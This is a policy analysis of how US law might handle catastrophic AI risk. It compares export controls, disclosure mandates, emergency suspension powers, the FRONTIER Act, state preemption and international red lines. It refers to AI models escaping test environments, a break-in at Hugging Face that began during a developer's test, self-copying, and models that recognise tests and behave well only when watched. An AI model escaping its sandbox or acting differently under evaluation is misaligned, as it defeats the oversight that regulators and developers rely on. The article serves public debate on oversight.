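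It is less clear how well this law fits AI models. Sending a model's weights abroad is much like exporting software. But a customer who uses a model through a website never receives the weights, and the Commerce Department has traditionally distinguished using software remotely from exporting it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

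Export controls also address a different problem, because they govern who may receive a technology. An order could keep a model from foreign users while its developer kept running it in badly isolated tests at home, which would have left Hugging Face no safer. The government can also lift a restriction for diplomatic or commercial reasons, even if nobody has made the model less dangerous.

Such an order is hard for a company to challenge. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary rules on judicial review, and officials do not have to publish a test that a model must pass. This makes export control useful in an emergency, but it also lets a few officials decide, with little explanation, who can use a product that hospitals and businesses might depend on.

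## The dispute over which law should carry these risks

Export controls can stop a model quickly, but Congress did not design them for that purpose. By early December 2026, it had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk, though members of both parties had introduced bills, and companies and campaign groups had drafted their own. President Trump calls the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Most others in the debate accept that the danger is real enough to need some law, but they disagree about which kind. Some want developers to disclose what they know, some want officials to be able to stop a dangerous model, some would rely on existing laws about how people use AI, and some want international bans.

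### The case for disclosure first

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with "a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". A detailed rule reflects what lawmakers knew when they wrote it. For example, a 2024 law might have required developers to test whether a chatbot would recite instructions for making a toxin. It would not have required them to test whether an agent would break out of its test environment, which was a more urgent question by 2026. A duty to publish a safety framework stays relevant longer because each developer has to describe the tests it uses now.

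The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that under California's SB 53 a developer could in effect announce that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". It cites the expert report on frontier AI that Governor Newsom commissioned, which used the tobacco industry as a warning. Cigarette companies misled the public even though the evidence against them was available, so the experts concluded that someone independent has to check what companies claim.

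Supporters can reply that further requirements can follow disclosure. Illinois added annual audits within about ten months of California's law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, sees support for disclosure and outside audits among both large developers and safety advocates.

This reply is more convincing for a state than for Congress. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a weak law fairly easily. ARI points out that changing a federal law can take years even when almost everyone agrees it needs changing. A federal version of SB 53 might therefore stay weak for a long time unless Congress also let an agency update it.

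### The case for a power to stop a model

In September 2026, ARI (2026), the Future of Life Institute and other groups asked Senate leaders for a law under which "the government, not AI companies" sets binding safety standards. They also wanted the law to require independent evaluations and let states go further. The signatories included Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so this position has support beyond AI specialists.

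Standards and audits take time, so ARI also wants an emergency power. If an auditor discovers that a model already in use can help people make a nerve agent, someone needs the legal authority to act that week. Waiting may also make oversight harder. "As the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them," Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

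The main objection is that officials will make mistakes. House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned Congress not to "smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Suspending a model would disrupt hospitals and businesses the same day, while nobody would see the disaster that the suspension prevented. Officials could also abuse the power. A commerce secretary who can switch off a company's main product can threaten a company that criticises the president, and the defence department's dispute with Anthropic shows how bad relations between the government and an AI company can get.

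The usual answer is to limit the power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains the limits:

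- A provisional order expires after 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
- A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days, unless the secretary makes a fresh finding.
- At a hearing the secretary has to justify the order, and the developer can then go to a federal court in Washington.
- The secretary must lift the order once the developer has met its conditions or the risk has passed.

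These limits protect better against bad faith than against honest error. A judge can tell whether the secretary gave reasons and followed the procedure, but will find it much harder to tell whether a test result was right.

### The case for existing law and one national standard

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked lawmakers to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI, AP reports. None of these aims concerns biological weapons or loss of control. The framework also favours using existing agencies rather than a new AI regulator, and a single national standard rather than differing state laws on AI development. In September Trump suggested that no new rules were necessary because existing powers were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according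 to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

There is a good argument for regulating how AI is used. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a chatbot writes the letter, and an agency that has approved medical devices for decades probably understands a diagnostic tool better than a new AI office would. A law on uses also applies when the user has downloaded a model from a foreign developer that American regulators can't reach.

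The argument for a national standard is mostly about cost and competition. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Training a separate model for each state is impractical, so developers may end up following the strictest large state's rules nationwide.

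These are separate arguments, although the same people often make both. Congress could impose one strict national standard on developers, or it could regulate only uses and leave the regulation of developers to the states. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models, but not from regulating how people use them. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, opposed its limits on state power.

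A law that regulates how AI is used applies only when a user has done something wrong. If a model escapes during a developer's own test, there may be no such person. ARI's president, Brad Carson, adds that states have acted while Congress stalled. MeriTalk quotes his statement on the June draft, in which he said that restricting the states would be "a generational mistake".

Supporters of existing law can answer that it can take effect before the final harm occurs. DNA suppliers can stop an order, and the threat of a lawsuit may make a developer more careful. This argument is fairly strong for biological weapons, at least if Congress makes screening compulsory, but weak for loss of control, since an escaped model can do damage through the internet without ordering anything from a supplier.

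### Voluntary arrangements

The Trump administration has so far preferred agreements with companies to legal requirements. In September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia and with Elon Musk of xAI. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but a company that ignores it breaks no law. AP reports that Trump has encouraged the industry's "self-policing".

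An executive order of 2 June 2026 takes a similar approach. It directs agencies to set up a scheme in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Voluntary schemes can start quickly, and officials may learn how to test models from them. But a company can leave when testing becomes inconvenient, which is probably when testing matters most.

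### Preemption as a ceiling or a floor

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal rule can set a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which they may exceed but not fall below.

Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents within seven days. California allows 15 days, and New York will allow 72 hours from January 2027. If the federal rule were a ceiling, the deadline would be seven days everywhere, including New York. If it were a floor, California's deadline would shorten to seven days, but New York could keep its 72 hours.

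In this example, the choice between a federal floor and a federal ceiling makes a difference of four days for a developer active in both states. The choice matters more for duties that Congress has not thought of. If an incident in 2028 revealed a gap in the federal rules, a state could fill it if those rules were a floor, but would have to wait for Congress if they were a ceiling.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the preemption. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would override only state duties on the catastrophic-risk subjects it covers, and would leave state laws on privacy, child safety and government purchasing in place. The narrower preemption persuaded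 Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, to endorse the bill, according to a release on Capitol Releases.

The July bill is still a ceiling on those subjects. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" could be read to spare laws that states had already passed.

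On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would keep state laws that protect people more and displace weaker ones. No bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, also wants federal law to set a minimum standard and has said he would reject a limit on how much further states can go.

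A federal floor is simple to apply to deadlines but not to requirements that differ in kind. If federal law required an audit every year and a state required one every two years by a better-qualified auditor, a court would have to decide which law protected the public more. Companies would then face some of the uncertainty that a national standard is supposed to remove.

### What Executive Order 14365 can and cannot do

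Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws that his administration considers excessive. The order directs the Justice Department to form a task force that will challenge such laws in court. It also directs the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with AI laws it considers onerous, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports.

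Through the order, the president can direct federal agencies, start lawsuits, ask Congress for a preemption law, and put pressure on state budgets where Congress has left the administration some discretion over funding. The order cannot repeal SB 53 or excuse a developer from obeying it. State law gives way to the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and valid regulations made under those acts, but not to a president's instructions to his own staff.

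The task force would therefore have to persuade a judge. It could argue that California burdens trade between states, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), letting California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. Broadband Breakfast reported that by June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts and Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue over the order.

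### The federal proposals compared

None of the five proposals in this table has legal force. Only the FRONTIER Act is an introduced bill with published text.

| Proposal | Risks named | Power over a model | Effect on state law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | CBRN and cyber weapons, serious crimes by autonomous models, loss of control | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict it | Ceiling on catastrophic-risk duties | Bill in a House committee |
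| Trahan's revision | Adds AI systems that help build new models | Depends on the final text | Floor | Outline |
| Anthropic's draft | Biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks | Government can block a release | Not reported | Company proposal |
| Senate draft by Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | The "greatest risks" of AI models | Government can try to block a release, perhaps through the courts | Blocks state laws on certain risks | Under negotiation in September, apparently not introduced since |
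| AI Threat Prevention Act | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, evading human control | Compulsory tests before use; ban on the most dangerous systems | Not stated in its summary | Proposal by an advocacy group |

The FRONTIER Act copies much of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, including its thresholds for casualties and damage, but fixes several weaknesses. It covers help with cyber weapons, so a human hacker's supervision would no longer exclude an attack from the definition. It makes any loss of control reportable, even if no one dies. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have been reportable, although the bill does not define loss of control. An official would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could not comply by simply stating that it does nothing.

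The bill also has weaknesses. The official could raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so a small biology model such as ESM3 would not be covered, however dangerous it became. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation, which would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor who compared only expected values would approve a model with $100 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be $50 billion, even though few people would accept that risk.

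Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If she did, the bill could lose the Republican support that made it unusual.

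Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model that imminently risked causing more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. Companies have an interest in rules that they already follow and their rivals may not, but few ask for a law that would let officials block their main product.

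For the Senate draft, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have instead discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. A broad standard can apply to new dangers as they emerge, but developers may not know whether they have met it until an official or a court decides. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce a bill in mid-September.

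The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 4 December, goes furthest of the five. According to its summary, the act would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys these systems, apparently including use inside the company. No member of Congress appears to have introduced it yet.

Another bill would not cover the event that inspired it. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in began during a test, and the main model involved had never been released.

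### What the proposals leave out

None of the five proposals gives developers or agencies a specific duty about state surveillance or concentration of power. Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. So a federal agency could use a frontier model to track millions of people without affecting the developer's duties, as long as the tracking was legal.

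Two other bills come slightly closer. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, mentions risks to civil liberties and healthy markets in its opening statement, but that statement creates no duty. The binding part of the bill is its evaluation programme. A developer that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

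The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities or could dominate people. According to WLRN, the sponsors' summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of domination. The ban might therefore prevent some of the AI systems a coup leader would want. It would not stop a president from replacing officials with obedient systems that fell short of superintelligence, and it has little to do with a company's market share.

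That bill would also create a cabinet department, and companies would need its permission to develop or release certain advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department would have a great deal of power over a technology that much of the economy may depend on, so the bill could increase one kind of concentration of power while reducing another.

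Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats according to Lau and colleagues. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and eleven to override a veto by Trump, assuming every senator voted and no Democrat dissented. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects new bills on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

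### International red lines

Supporters of red lines want some AI capabilities or uses banned everywhere, because a national ban may only move the work abroad. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence is "comparable to playing Russian roulette". If he is right, a fine after a catastrophe would be useless. More than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. It asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, but with a few weeks left, no such agreement exists.

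A treaty would need a threshold at which developers must stop. In 2024 scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy itself without human approval. Tests measure how often a model copies itself, and a short test can miss a rare success. If a model copies itself in one attempt out of a hundred, a tester who makes 20 attempts has an 82 percent chance of never seeing it happen (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 300 attempts. The treaty would therefore have to specify how many attempts testers make, which tools they give the model and whether they remove its safeguards.

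Verification would probably be harder still. Inspectors would struggle to count models as they count missiles, because a model is a file that anyone can copy. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which other countries could detect from its power use. They would then have to find out whether its chips were training a banned model or serving ordinary customers, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors examine its best models.

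An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. The remaining difficulty is that a company could move to a country that had not signed. Members could respond by refusing to sell advanced chips to outsiders, since only a few companies make them. This would work only if governments kept their export policies steady. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records show that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia later halted shipments of its chip.

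Critics conclude that careless countries would cheat on such a treaty while careful ones obeyed it. Supporters can point to governments' shared interest in avoiding loss of control over AI. That interest does not extend to mass surveillance, which also appears on lists of possible red lines, because many governments want to use it themselves.

Talks at the United Nations are at an early stage. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can make binding rules. In September 2026, technology executives urged the UN to act, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The Security Council could make binding rules, but any permanent member could veto them.

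The same month, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a new dialogue, which the two governments called by different names. The channel could help if an escaped agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because the first country could explain that it had not ordered the attack. The channel does not ban anything or provide for inspections.

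### Questions of fact behind the dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much growth to give up for safety. But the positions also depend on factual claims that evidence could at least partly settle.

The case for disclosure assumes that it changes what companies do. A much-cited test comes from Los Angeles, which began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the result with more data and found that it did not hold up, because the grades had arrived just after a severe salmonella outbreak. Even that policy had advantages that SB 53 lacks. An inspector awarded the grade, and diners could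 choose another restaurant. An AI developer largely describes itself, and the people at risk may not be its customers. The most useful evidence would be cases in which a developer delayed or changed a model because outsiders had read its framework.

Whether use-based law works in time depends on how quickly the harm becomes irreversible and who notices it first. A court can limit the damage from illegal surveillance after it has begun, but not from a released pathogen. However, someone planning a biological attack might spend months preparing, which gives the police a chance to catch them first. In the Hugging Face case, the victim discovered the attack before the developer did. Someone could therefore reasonably favour use-based law for surveillance and early duties on developers for biological weapons.

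A power to block a model's release works only if the regulator can judge the model beforehand. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a new model and allow one possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He may be right about the clearances, but reviewers who have them would still face the problem that some models can recognise a test.

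A hypothetical example shows why the quality of the tests matters. Suppose 10 of 200 new models are dangerous, and the regulator's test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. The regulator would stop 8 dangerous models, miss 2, and wrongly stop 19 of the 190 safe ones, so about 70 percent of the models it stopped would be harmless. If one missed model could kill thousands of people, delaying 19 safe models by a month or two might be justified. But if models learned to behave well in tests and the detection rate fell to 20 percent, the regulator would still delay 19 safe models while stopping only 2 dangerous ones, and the other 8 would go on sale with its approval.
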